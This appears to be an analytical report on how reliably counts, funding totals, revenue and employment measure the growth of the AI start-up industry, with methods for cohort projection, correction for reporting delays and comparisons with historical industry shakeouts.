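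The closure rate among internet companies was also not unusual for a new industry. Among those that survived through 1999, an average of 14% closed each year. American carmakers left their industry at 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and tyre makers at 10% between 1905 and 1920. Exit rates then rose during those industries' shakeouts, to 21% among carmakers in 1910–11 and 30% among tyre makers in 1921. Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that internet companies survived fairly well because too few had entered. Investors believed that only companies that grew very fast could win, which may have discouraged smaller entrants and left the others with less competition. The survival rates fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the study did not observe companies that never started.

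The 48% survival rate depends on two choices about what to count. The researchers counted 57 acquired companies as survivors, provided that the sale came before any bankruptcy. Counting them as exits would lower survival to about 41%. The researchers also left out 205 internet ventures that never sold anything. If these counted as failures and the acquired companies still counted as survivors, survival would be about 38%. Neither change brings the failure rate near 90%.

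The fund's proposals were an imperfect sample because companies that ask for venture capital differ from those that don't. The researchers also found some evidence that this fund had attracted weaker companies than average, which would make 48% too low. The same article cites a separate study that broadly agrees, in which 55% of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses were still active at least two years after the market reached its lowest point in 2002.

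Accelerators, venture funds and grant agencies have received applications from AI founders throughout the current boom, and they know the date of each one. If they keep the rejected applications as well as the successful ones, researchers could follow all the applicants in the same way.

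## Which growth indicators hold up

Following every applicant to an accelerator or a fund takes years. Until somebody does it, forecasters and ministers have to judge the growth of the AI industry from figures that already exist. Five questions bring out most of the weaknesses in those figures:

- Does the publisher date each event to when it happened, or to when it came to light?
- Do the data record exits?
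- Does the definition of an AI company stay the same?
- How far do later editions change the recent values?
- Do a few giant companies drive the total?

In the table, "yes" always means the indicator passes. Counts of new companies, funding rounds or dollars don't require data on exits, so they have a dash in the exits column.

| Indicator | Dated on time | Exits recorded | AI definition fixed | Few revisions | Not driven by giants |
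|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of active companies | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Incorporations | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Business applications | Yes | – | No | Yes | Yes |
| Newly funded companies | Partly | – | Partly | No | Yes |
| Venture dollars | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | No |
| Deal counts | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Total revenue | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
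| Total employment | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Revenue or employment of the same surviving companies | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Net entry | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Companies still operating at age three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The number of active companies, which ministers quote most, passes only the last test. The indicator in the bottom row passes all five, but only if a researcher fixes each cohort's membership when its companies are founded and checks every company by name. None of the publishers discussed so far does this for AI companies.

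### Incorporations and business applications

A registry records the exact date of every incorporation, so later closures don't change how many companies registered in a given month, provided the researcher also counts the dissolved ones. The weak point is the definition of an AI company. Analysts have to search company names, so a fashion for "AI" in names can raise the count even if no more founders are building AI.

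In the United States, applications for Employer Identification Numbers give an even earlier signal, and the Census Bureau publishes them monthly. Gallacher (2026), in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, lists applications for 19 sectors. Summed across those sectors, monthly applications rose 14%, from about 419,000 in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, to about 478,000 in March 2026. Professional, scientific and technical services supplied 41% of the increase.

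But two narrower counts of the same forms fell over the period: applications that state a plan to pay wages, and "corrected" applications, which leave out filings unlikely to produce an employer. In Gallacher's regressions, a sector near the middle of his scale of exposure to AI had 13% more applications than in October 2022 but 28% fewer with planned wages. He suggests that AI may be helping people start businesses without staff. The Census Bureau has not yet published counts of the businesses formed from applications made after 2022, so nobody can check this.

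Sectors more exposed to AI saw faster growth in applications. One extra point on the exposure scale, which runs from about −2 for farming to 2 for finance, was associated with 15 percentage points more growth. The gap appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, then returned in the spring of 2024 and has lasted since. Gallacher warns that other trends in those sectors could explain the gap. When he divided the economy into 83 industries, the link was close to zero unless he gave the larger industries more weight.

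Exposure measures how much of a sector's work AI could help with, not whether the applicant sells AI, so a new law practice counts as highly exposed. The monthly figures quickly show whether Americans are starting more businesses, and in which sectors, but researchers can't tell how many are AI companies without reading the text on the forms, as Dinlersoz and colleagues did.

### The AI Index series

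The most widely quoted worldwide series comes from the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,499 "newly funded" AI companies in 2025, 71% more than the year before. The bank MUFG reprints the earlier values from the previous edition:

| Year | Newly funded AI companies | Change on previous year |
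|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 495 | |
| 2014 | 568 | 15% |
| 2015 | 572 | 1% |
| 2016 | 712 | 24% |
| 2017 | 983 | 38% |
| 2018 | 1,234 | 26% |
| 2019 | 1,198 | −3% |
| 2020 | 1,406 | 17% |
| 2021 | 1,876 | 33% |
| 2022 | 1,601 | −15% |
| 2023 | 1,891 | 18% |
| 2024 | 2,049 | 8% |
| 2025 | 3,499 | 71% |

The data firm Quid produces the counts. According to Stanford HAI's appendix, Quid searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keeps companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Its company records come from Crunchbase and the financial database Capital IQ. They include companies that have gone out of business, so a closure should not remove a company from an earlier year's count.

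Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), which republishes the series, notes that the $1.5 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation. American prices rose by more than a third between 2013 and 2025, so a company that raised $1.2 million in 2013 missed the threshold, while one that raised the equivalent amount in 2025 passed it. This makes growth look slightly faster than it was.

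Revisions are a bigger problem. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gave 1,812 companies for 2023, up 40.6%, which implies about 1,289 for 2022. A year later, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gave 1,891 for 2023 and 1,601 for 2022, the latter 24% more than the 2024 report implied. These revisions alone reduced reported growth for 2023 from 40.6% to 18%.

The count of generative AI companies for 2023 changed even more, from 99 to 179 after revision. Comparing the 214 reported for 2024 with the first count gives growth of 116%, but comparing it with the revised count gives 20%.

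Stanford HAI says such changes occur because Quid keeps adding companies to its database. Relabelling is probably another reason, because firms that later add "AI" to their descriptions can be included in the counts for earlier years.

If the figures for 2024 and 2025 were revised upward in the same proportions as those for 2022 and 2023, growth in 2025 would fall from 71% to about 43%. This may not happen, since the 2026 edition left the worldwide count for 2024 at 2,049. It also seems to have left the older national counts unchanged. The previous edition's total for the United States from 2013 to 2024 was 6,956, and adding the 1,953 companies for 2025 gives the new total of 8,909. The totals for Britain and China add up the same way.

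The American count for 2024 is uncertain. One chart in the 2025 edition gives 1,073 and another gives 1,143, while the growth rate in the 2026 edition implies about 1,098. These counts put American growth in 2025 at 82%, 71% and 78% respectively.

The keywords stayed the same over these years, but what they indicate about a start-up changed. Suppose that 6,000 start-ups raise their first sizeable round every year, and the share with AI in their descriptions rises from 34% to 58%. The count then grows 71%, from 2,040 to 3,480, although investors back no more start-ups than before. A rising share like this probably explains part of the actual increase in 2025. An analyst could measure its effect by checking how fast the total number of newly funded companies in the same database grew.

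### First rounds or any rounds

No edition since 2024 defines "newly funded". A company that raised money in 2021, 2023 and 2025 would appear in the series once if the term meant a first round, and three times if it meant any round. The 2024 edition uses "new AI companies" and "new startups receiving funding" for the same counts, which suggests the term means a first round.

The number of funding rounds also suggests that the 3,499 companies were not all those that raised money in 2025. Stanford HAI counts 5,505 private funding events that year, so if the company count were complete, each company would have raised 1.6 rounds on average. The same calculation gives 1.7 for 2024 and 2.1 for 2023. Start-ups usually go a year or more between rounds, so these averages are too high, unless many of the events were small payments to companies that fell short of the threshold that year.

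If the series counts first rounds, 2,006 of the events in 2025 were later rounds for companies already in the series. It has 14,585 companies for 2013 to 2024, so about 14% of them would have raised money again in 2025. That share is plausible because many had closed, been acquired or become profitable by then. "Newly funded" therefore most likely means a company's first qualifying round, although only Quid or Stanford HAI could confirm it.

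Under either meaning, the series does not count foundings. It counts a company that opened in 2015 and first raised money in 2025 under 2025, and it omits companies that never take outside money. The title of Our World in Data's *Newly founded AI companies* (2026) is therefore wrong, although the description in the same metadata record uses "newly-funded". Anyone who downloads the data under that name could easily mistake the 3,499 funding events for foundings.

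### Venture dollars and deal counts

AI venture funding is concentrated in a few companies. In 2025, AI companies raised a record $244 billion in 7,176 venture deals, according to PitchBook figures that MUFG reprints. Four of those deals made up 30% of the money, the largest being OpenAI's $40 billion. The other 7,172 averaged about $24 million.

Funding was even more concentrated in the first half of 2026. In SimpleClosure's figures for American start-ups of all kinds, rounds below $100 million totaled about $52 billion, less than Anthropic's single round of $65 billion. If Anthropic had closed that round at the end of July, the half-year total would have been a sixth lower, with no change for any other start-up.

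AI's share of funding is smaller in a sample without most of the largest companies. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) covers only start-ups on its platform, which raised $30.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. AI companies received just over 60% of this, compared with 86% in SimpleClosure's figures for the half-year. Even on Carta, companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind most AI products, took nearly a quarter of the AI money. Their median valuation at Series A, the first large round after seed funding, was around $300 million, against $55 million for start-ups outside AI. Totals that include these companies are a poor guide to an ordinary AI company's chance of raising money.

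Publishers also disagree about what to include. For 2025, Stanford HAI reports $344.7 billion of private investment, about $100 billion more than PitchBook. Stanford HAI uses Quid's definition, which covers private sales of shares or debt and so probably includes deals that PitchBook doesn't class as venture capital. Neither total is wrong, but a forecaster who switched from PitchBook to Stanford HAI between years would see a 41% jump from the change in definition alone.

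Quid's figures leave out state money. State-sponsored investment funds in China, known as government guidance funds, put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid records only $131.8 billion of private investment in China from 2013 to 2025. The widely quoted figure that American companies received 23 times as much investment as Chinese ones in 2025 therefore understates China's spending.

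A count of deals is much less sensitive to giant rounds, because OpenAI's round and a $2 million seed round each count once. But details of small deals reach the databases late or not at all. In the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the number of funding events fell from 3,977 in 2023 to 3,526 in 2024. Events of undisclosed size fell by 473, while events of known size rose by 22. The apparent drop could easily be a change in how Quid recorded deals of undisclosed size.

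Both the number of events and the dollar total for 2023 were 9% higher than in the previous edition. These increases are smaller than the revision to the 2022 count of newly funded companies, but larger than the change in private investment that many investors would say makes a year good or bad.

Deal counts also differ on whether 2025 was a record. PitchBook counted 7,176 deals, well below the 2021 peak of about 10,000, while Stanford HAI's count of newly funded companies was 87% above its 2021 level. PitchBook includes later rounds, and probably small ones below Quid's threshold, so investors may have moved from many small investments in existing companies to larger first rounds. PitchBook may also not have recorded some small 2025 deals yet. An investor judging how widely money is spreading should look at both series and the median round.

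### Revenue, and teams that shrink

Revenue shows whether customers will pay for AI, which a count of companies cannot. Very few sellers earn most of it. Stanford HAI's chart of annualised revenue (the recent rate of sales projected over a full year) uses estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and runs to early 2026. It shows OpenAI at $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion, together 98% of the revenue of the five developers included. If a hundred start-ups with annual sales of $5 million each had closed at the time, the lost revenue would have been about 1% of those two companies' combined total.

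Adding up companies' revenue also counts some money more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI writing tool, whose maker pays $60 to a model developer, which pays $40 to an AI cloud provider. The customer spent $100, but the three companies report $200 in revenue. If start-ups buy more of their inputs from one another, total revenue can rise without customers spending more. Gross value added avoids this by subtracting what each company pays its suppliers, but few young companies publish the accounts needed to calculate it.

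Employment is spread more evenly across companies, and governments usually have good records of it. But AI may be changing how many people a start-up needs. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021, using LinkedIn profiles to count staff. They estimated the share of each company's tasks that generative AI could do, based on the company's mix of jobs just before ChatGPT came out.

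A start-up whose tasks were all exposed cut employment by 8% relative to one with no exposure. The gap opened within two quarters and lasted until the data ended in 2025. The cuts fell mostly on junior staff and on people who carry out work rather than direct it. Start-ups whose founders had a technical background cut the most.

More exposed start-ups made 64% more code contributions on the software platform GitHub. They were also 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and 21% more likely to receive venture funding. Headcount alone would have suggested that these companies were declining.

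The effect on a typical company was modest. The average start-up had 31% of its tasks exposed, so it cut about 2.5% of its staff if the effect is proportional to exposure. The study measures exposure rather than use. Gupta and colleagues found that exposed companies advertised more jobs involving generative AI, which suggests that they adopted it, though some may not have. Most of the start-ups don't sell AI, and companies founded since 2022 may have needed fewer people from the beginning.

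In the local markets most exposed to generative AI, the number of start-ups formed rose by 6% and the average start-up was 4% smaller. Total employment hardly changed, so counting companies would have shown growth that counting jobs did not. For AI companies, then, headcount is still the right measure of how many people the industry employs, but it is becoming a poor substitute for output. Comparing headcount with revenue for the same companies would show how far it has diverged from output.

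### Why following only survivors flatters growth

Following the same companies over time keeps new arrivals out of a growth rate, but it usually leaves out companies that closed, as with the British companies on both lists.

The economists Steven Davis and John Haltiwanger popularised a growth rate that keeps them in. It divides a company's change in size by its average size at the two dates:

g = (E₂ − E₁) / ((E₁ + E₂)/2)

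Here E₁ and E₂ are employment (or revenue) at the start and end. An ordinary percentage is undefined for a company that starts at zero, while this rate is +200% for every entrant and −200% for every company that closes. It also treats growth and decline alike. A company that goes from 10 employees to 20 grows by 67%, and one that goes from 20 to 10 shrinks by 67%. The ordinary percentages would be +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the two companies' combined employment has not changed.

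In this invented industry, company C closes during the year and company E opens:

| Company | Employees at start | Employees at end | Average | Symmetric growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 12.5 | +40% |
| B | 20 | 24 | 22 | +18% |
| C | 30 | 0 | 15 | −200% |
| D | 40 | 36 | 38 | −11% |
| E | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | +200% |
| All | 100 | 90 | 95 | −11% |

Weighting each company's growth rate by its average size gives the rate for the whole industry, −10/95 or −11%. The industry's total change can therefore be split by source. Entry added 15 jobs, survivors added a net 5, and closures removed 30.

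One of the four companies closed during the year. The three survivors grew from 70 employees to 75, or 7%, but employment across all four fell from 100 to 75, or 25%. Only the second figure reflects the prospects of someone who joined one of the four at the start of the year without knowing which would close. The gap between the two figures usually widens with time, because more companies close and the survivors are increasingly the ones that did well.

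Counting only survivors can also overstate growth in earlier years, because companies often shrink before they close. If C had gone from 50 employees to 30 in the previous year, a researcher who selected only this year's survivors would leave out that decline too.

The symmetric rate depends on correct information about exits. Suppose a listed company with 40 employees buys a listed start-up with 20 and keeps everyone. The start-up's rate is −200% and the buyer's is +40%, and the weighted total is correctly zero because no jobs were lost. But if the buyer is a bank that is not on the list of AI companies, the list loses 20 jobs that still exist. An older company that adopts the AI label enters at +200%, as though it had hired all its staff that year. Researchers have to mark both kinds of case before they calculate the rate.

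### Net entry and companies that reach age three

Net entry is births minus exits, usually as a share of active companies. It shows whether the industry is gaining or losing companies, which is what most readers want to learn from a count. But it is a small difference between two large numbers, which the publisher receives with different delays.

Suppose 1,000 companies open in a year and 800 exit, so net entry is 200. If the publisher has found 90% of the openings and 60% of the exits when it reports, it announces a gain of 420, more than twice the true figure. If it finds companies through their websites and has so far found only 40% of the openings, with the same 60% of exits, it announces a loss of 80. Net entry becomes useful two or three years later, when the counts of openings and exits have settled.

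A slower figure avoids most of these problems. For each cohort, a researcher counts the companies still operating three years after birth. In this invented example, the later cohort has many more births but a lower survival rate:

| Cohort | Births | Share operating at age three | Companies operating at age three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,000 | 58% | 580 |
| 2022 | 1,300 | 48% | 624 |

Company births rose by 30%, but the number of lasting companies rose by only 8%. The number of lasting companies depends on both formation and survival rates, which may move in opposite directions. They did for American AI applicants, who were more likely than other applicants to become employers but less likely to survive as employers.

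A fair comparison between cohorts includes only companies that were founded as AI companies, because adding firms that took up AI later makes the older cohorts look stronger every year. The researcher also has to check each company at the same age with the same evidence, such as a working product or recent accounts, and count acquired companies separately.

The drawback is the delay. At the end of 2026, the latest cohort to have reached age three is from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The many companies that first raised money in 2025 will not reach that age until 2028 or later. Checking at age one or two would shorten the wait, but venture-backed companies often have enough cash to last that long whatever their prospects.

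### What each indicator can support

| Indicator | What it can support | Main error | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of active companies | Rough size of the industry at one date, under one definition | Unrecorded closures and relabelled older firms | Size too high; growth too high when coverage or the AI label spreads |
| Incorporations | Early sign of founders' interest in AI | Fashion in company names; companies that never trade | Growth too high in a boom |
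| Business applications | Early sign of new American businesses, by sector | Many applications never produce a working business, and none has an AI code | Too high |
| Newly funded companies | Number of companies raising a first sizeable round under an AI description | Relabelling, and later additions to earlier years | First published growth often too high |
| Venture dollars | Investors' willingness to finance the largest developers | A few giant rounds | Too high as a guide to the typical company |
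| Deal counts | How widely investors are spreading their money | Small deals that arrive late | Latest year too low |
| Total revenue | Demand for AI, mainly from the largest sellers | Sales between AI companies, and older revenue relabelled as AI | Too high |
| Total employment | Number of people who work for AI companies | Smaller teams, when used as a measure of output | Growth in output too low |
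| Revenue or employment of surviving companies | Performance of companies that lasted | Closed companies drop out | Too high |
| The same for all original companies, with closures at zero | Growth of a fixed group | Absorbed companies look like failures | Too low |
| Net entry | Whether the industry is gaining companies, after two or three years | Births and exits have different delays | Either; too high when closures surge |
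| Companies operating at age three | Lasting additions to the industry | Closures not yet found | Too high until somebody checks each company |

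## Forecasting the number of AI companies from births and exits

There are two main ways to forecast how many AI companies a country will have in five years. A forecaster can extend the curve of the stock, either by assuming that recent growth continues or by fitting a statistical model to past totals. The alternative is cohort projection, which population forecasters use. It follows each year's births forward as they age and adds up the survivors:

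N(T) = sum over birth years b of B(b) × S(T − b)

N(T) is the stock in year T, B(b) is the number of companies born in year b, and S(a) is the share of a cohort still operating independently at age a. Acquisition enters as a separate exit:

S(a) = 1 − F(a) − A(a)

F(a) is the cumulative incidence of closure by age a, and A(a) is the cumulative incidence of acquisitions that end a company. If 28% of a cohort remains at age three, 1,000 births contribute 280 companies to the stock three years later.

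A forecaster can estimate how many of today's companies will stay open from the number of companies of each age and their survival rates. The original number of births, which a truncated list would understate, isn't needed. If 600 companies are three years old, and 60% of a cohort reaches age three but only 30% reaches age eight, about 300 of the 600 will still be open in five years.

### Two industries with the same past

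Two hypothetical industries each grew from 8,000 to 10,000 companies in the past year. In the first, 2,800 companies opened, 6% of the existing ones closed and buyers absorbed another 4%. In the second, 4,400 opened, 25% of the existing ones closed and buyers absorbed another 5%. A curve fitted to these totals is the same for both industries. The cohort projections below keep births and exit rates constant, and assume that no company exits in the calendar year it opens.

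| Years from now | Curve extended at 25% a year | Slow-turnover industry | Fast-turnover industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 12,500 | 11,800 | 11,400 |
| 2 | 15,625 | 13,420 | 12,380 |
| 3 | 19,531 | 14,878 | 13,066 |
| 4 | 24,414 | 16,190 | 13,546 |
| 5 | 30,518 | 17,371 | 13,882 |

The curve is 76% too high for the first industry and more than twice the right figure for the second. A straight line that adds 2,000 companies a year reaches 20,000, which is still too high for both industries. This is because exits rise with the number of active companies, while births do not.

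The 25% curve would be right if births also grew by 25% a year. By the fifth year, births would have to reach about 8,500 in the slow industry and 13,400 in the fast one, three times as many as today. Anyone who extends the curve is therefore forecasting that births will triple, usually without knowing it.

If births halve from next year, the slow industry still grows to about 11,600 companies in five years, while the fast one shrinks to about 7,800.

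Cohort projection has its own weakness because it requires a forecast of births. Most people who will be alive in five years have already been born, but in the slow industry two thirds of the companies that will be open in five years have yet to be founded, and in the fast one 88%. A sensible forecaster would run the projection with high and low values for births and exit rates, and publish the range of results.

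The method is most useful when exit rates depend on age. Suppose a list has 10,000 companies, of which 8,000 have just opened and the rest are at least two years old. If 5% of companies exit in each of their first two years and 20% exit each year after that, the list loses 800 of these companies in the first year, 700 in the second and 1,700 in the third. Losses jump in the third year because the large cohort has reached the age at which companies run out of money, even though the exit rate at each age has stayed the same. A forecaster who knows the companies' ages can predict the jump two years ahead.

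The total, the active companies and the exits always add up because they all come from the same births and exit rates. Ashraf and colleagues fitted their four series separately, so their forecasts for 2030 contradict one another.

The formula covers only companies that were AI companies from birth, so a forecast of a list like the British government's needs another term for those relabelled as AI companies later. Projecting the two groups separately would be better than including a guess about relabelling in the number of births.

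### Correcting recent births and closures

A projection depends most on the latest counts of births and closures, which are also the least complete. Epidemiologists have the same problem during an outbreak. People who fall ill this week may take another week or two to reach the official count, so the latest figures can make the epidemic seem to be fading. Epidemiologists check how quickly earlier counts filled up, then scale up the latest ones in proportion. Insurers estimate unreported claims in much the same way.

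A publisher of company lists can do this if it has kept dated snapshots. In this invented example, it saves a copy every December and counts how many closures from each earlier year are on record:

| Year of closure | Known one year later | Known two years later | Known three years later | Corrected closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| 2022 | 240 | 480 | 600 | 600 |
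| 2023 | 260 | 520 | 650 | 650 |
| 2024 | 300 | 600 | | 750 |
| 2025 | 330 | | | 825 |

In the three oldest rows, the publisher knew of 40% of closures after one year and 80% after two. It therefore divides the 600 known closures of 2024 by 0.8 and the 330 of 2025 by 0.4, which gives 750 and 825. The uncorrected counts for 2021 to 2025 in the December 2026 snapshot are 500, 600, 650, 600 and 330, so closures appear to have halved since 2023, but the corrected counts rise every year.

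Births need the same correction, using the share of births that the publisher usually knows of after a given time. If the list contains 1,200 births for 2025 and that share is 80% after one year, the estimate is 1,200 / 0.8 = 1,500.

Correcting only births or only closures can be worse than correcting neither. With a stock of 10,000 companies, 1,500 births a year and 825 closures (8.25% of the stock), the cohort projection gives about 12,900 companies after five years. The raw figures, 1,200 births and 330 closures, give 14,100, which is 9% too high, since the missing births offset some of the missing closures. Corrected births with raw closures give 15,500, which is 20% too high.

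The correction assumes that events come to light at the same pace as before. This fails whenever the publisher changes its software or a registry changes its procedures. The monthly figures from Companies House show how much the outage of June 2026 reduced strike-offs:

| 2026 | Incorporations | Companies struck off | Change in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 67,059 | 66,206 | +1,405 |
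| May | 62,091 | 62,592 | −36 |
| June | 63,137 | 27,717 | +35,970 |

The change also includes restored companies and a few other movements. If strike-offs in June had matched the average of the previous two months, the register would have grown by about 660 companies over the quarter instead of 37,339. Scaling up June's strike-offs by the usual factor would not have helped, because that factor no longer applied.

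The method also treats the records as complete after three years. If a tenth of closures are never found, every corrected closure count is a tenth too low, although the trend is still right. Each event must be recorded with the date it happened, because the delay can't be measured if a publisher dates closures by when it found them. Relabelled companies must be excluded from births, or they will look like births that the publisher was slow to find.

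The small number of closures adds a further error. Chance alone could move the count of 330 by about 36 either way, which becomes about 90 in the corrected figure after dividing by 0.4. The estimate for the newest year is therefore always the roughest, and the publisher should give it with a range.

### When companies disappear and output grows

Even corrected births and exit rates may not stay constant for long. In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper traced the histories of dozens of new products and found that the number of producers typically rose for years, then fell steeply in what economists call a shakeout. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, report that output generally keeps rising during a shakeout, as the remaining firms and new entrants replace the capacity of those that exit.

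American car making is the best-known case. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, used a list of every make sold to the public from 1895 to 1966 to date each firm's entry and exit. The number of car makers peaked at 272 in 1909 and was down to nine by 1941. Sales went the other way, according to Cain, in *Motor-vehicle factory sales, by vehicle type*:

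| | 1909 | 1929 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers | 272 | | 9 |
| Passenger cars sold by factories | 123,900 | 4,455,100 | 3,779,600 |

Sales grew thirtyfold while 97% of the firms disappeared. The average wholesale value of a car fell from about $1,280 in 1909 to $630 in 1929, not adjusted for inflation.

The fall in births was an early sign of the shakeout, while sales nearly quadrupled between 1909 and 1913. Births peaked at 82 firms in 1907, two years before the number of active firms peaked. Exits exceeded births by 1910, and only about 15 firms entered each year from 1911 to 1922. A forecaster in 1909 who tracked only the number of active firms would have seen growth, but separate counts of births and exits would have given at least some reason to doubt that it would continue.

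The size of the peak depends on the source. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) used a different almanac, which missed many small firms, and found a peak of only about 55 car makers, though the rise and fall looked much the same. A count can be too high or too low and still show a shakeout, as long as its coverage stays constant.

Economists disagree about the cause. In Klepper's model, firms spend on research to lower their costs, and a large firm gains more from each improvement because it spreads the expense over more cars. Early entrants have had longer to grow, so they do more research and cut their costs further. Eventually prices fall so low that even a capable newcomer can't enter at a profit, so entry stops while weaker firms keep leaving.

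*The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), by Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald, attributes the shakeout among American tyre makers in the 1920s to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916. The mixer raised the efficient size of a tyre maker, and firms that failed to adopt the new technology left the industry. Jovanovic and Tse propose a third cause. Firms tend to leave when their original equipment wears out or becomes obsolete and they must decide whether to buy more, so a burst of investment at an industry's birth produces a burst of exits later. They found that shakeouts came sooner where prices fell faster, but they could make that comparison for only eight products. Their evidence on equipment is better. Planes averaged 17 years old at American airlines that shut down and about ten at those that survived.

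The case for a shakeout in AI is strongest for developers of large general-purpose models. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million, so developers with more users can spread that cost further, which is the kind of advantage Klepper describes. Chips also become outdated within a few years, and in Jovanovic and Tse's account, such fast technical progress points to an early shakeout.

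Beraja and Buera compared the sizes of large firms (at the 90th percentile) and small ones (at the 10th) among venture-backed American firms in 155 narrow digital and AI industries. In the median industry, large firms were about 40 times the size of small ones, similar to the ratio in deep learning. The ratio among car makers at that industry's peak was 33. In their model, wide gaps in size lead many firms to enter in the hope of winning most of the market, and most of them leave once a few have succeeded. They conclude that governments can wait to support small competitors until an industry has become too concentrated.

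The comparison is rough because the data group AI firms into broad bands by number of employees, the widest being 251 to 10,000, while car makers are measured by units sold. Beraja and Buera also find that the number of active firms peaked only recently in almost all of the industries, which they take to mean that these industries are still young. If closures went unrecorded, the data would show the same recent peak even if a shakeout had begun.

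The main argument against expecting the same in AI is that AI companies, unlike car makers, do not all compete in one market. A firm that reads medical scans doesn't compete with one that drafts contracts. Shakeouts in these markets could come at different times, so growth in some could partly offset losses in others. The number of laser makers rose for 35 years while new uses for lasers kept opening separate markets, but it then halved in about ten. Many AI start-ups also rent their models from a large developer, so they can benefit from its cost reductions without doing the research themselves.

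The historical cases are also a selected group. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) covers cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin because all four had sharp shakeouts. These cases are therefore more useful for understanding how a shakeout happens than for estimating how likely one is.

A shakeout seems likely among developers of general-purpose models, but there are too few of them to change a national count much. The count depends mostly on thousands of very small firms, and the car makers are a poor guide to them. Entry was also still rising, both in the British registrations that Ingham reported and in first funding rounds worldwide.

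A careful forecaster would still include a shakeout as one scenario. Suppose the exit rate in the slow industry above doubles to 20% at once, and births fall by 700 a year after next year, reaching zero in the fifth year. The stock rises to 10,800 next year, barely changes in the second year and falls to about 7,000 by the fifth. If output per company also grows by 30% a year, the industry ends up producing 2.6 times as much as today with 30% fewer companies, so judging it by the number of companies would be misleading.

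### What a statistical office could publish

Outsiders can't make these projections from a total alone. The cheapest improvement would be a yearly table that reconciles the opening stock with the closing one. The figures here are invented:

| Line | Companies | Where the publisher would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock, as first published | 5,000 | Last year's snapshot |
| Earlier births found late | +200 | Registration dates |
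| Earlier closures found late | −150 | Company register, website checks |
| Opening stock, corrected | 5,050 | |
| Births | +900 | Registration dates |
| Older companies relabelled in | +400 | Registration dates, saved website text |
| Closures | −350 | Company register, website checks |
| Acquisitions that ended a company | −100 | Deal announcements, checked against the register |
| Companies relabelled out | −80 | Researchers' review |
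| Effect of a changed rule | +60 | Old and new rules run on the same data |
| Closing stock | 5,880 | This year's snapshot |

The headline count grew by 17.6%. Births minus closures and acquisitions were 450, or 8.9% of the corrected opening stock, so about half of the headline growth came from relabelling, corrections and the new rule.

Companies House already does this for the whole British register. Since July 2026, its statistics have included monthly additions and removals that account for the change in the register's size, so readers can tell that the jump in June came from missing strike-offs. The British AI study has already matched its 2022 list to its 2024 one, so most of the lines could probably be filled in from its existing data.

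The second improvement is to save a snapshot of every edition, with company numbers, so that anyone can measure the delays. A list of 5,862 companies is a small file, so the obstacle is more likely to be legal than technical. Ashraf and colleagues, for example, published their code but not their company data, which belong to Glass.ai. A publisher in that position could keep the snapshot private and release only the counts, like those in the table of closures known after one, two and three years.

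A publisher should also keep a series with a fixed definition of an AI company alongside the updated one. When it changes its definition, it applies the old and new versions to the same year's data and links the two series. Suppose a list has 1,000 companies in the first year, 1,100 in the second under the old definition or 1,400 under the new one, and 1,540 in the third under the new definition. The published totals grow by 54%, but the industry grew by 10% each year, or 21% in total. The publisher still needs the updated series to describe the industry's current size, because fixed definitions become dated as vocabulary changes.

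The last step is to link the list to company and tax registers, which would supply births, deaths, jobs and sales without another survey. Britain has most of what this requires. ONS's *Business demography, quarterly, UK* (2026) reports births and deaths from the official business register by broad industry and region. If the government gave ONS the registration numbers of the AI companies on its list, ONS could mark them on the register and produce the same statistics for them, including survival by cohort. The tables would have to be fairly coarse, because figures for some small groups would reveal individual firms. The US Census Bureau's work on applications for employer numbers shows that such a link is feasible and can start before a company has any employees.

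ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026, sets out a plan to estimate AI's contribution to the economy within the national accounts, the system behind GDP. ONS has identified the product categories it considers relevant to AI, but says existing economic statistics are not detailed enough to isolate AI's effect. Because the plan starts from products, it could capture the AI output of a bank or a car maker that does not appear on any list of AI companies. It would not supply the data on company births and exits that a cohort projection needs.
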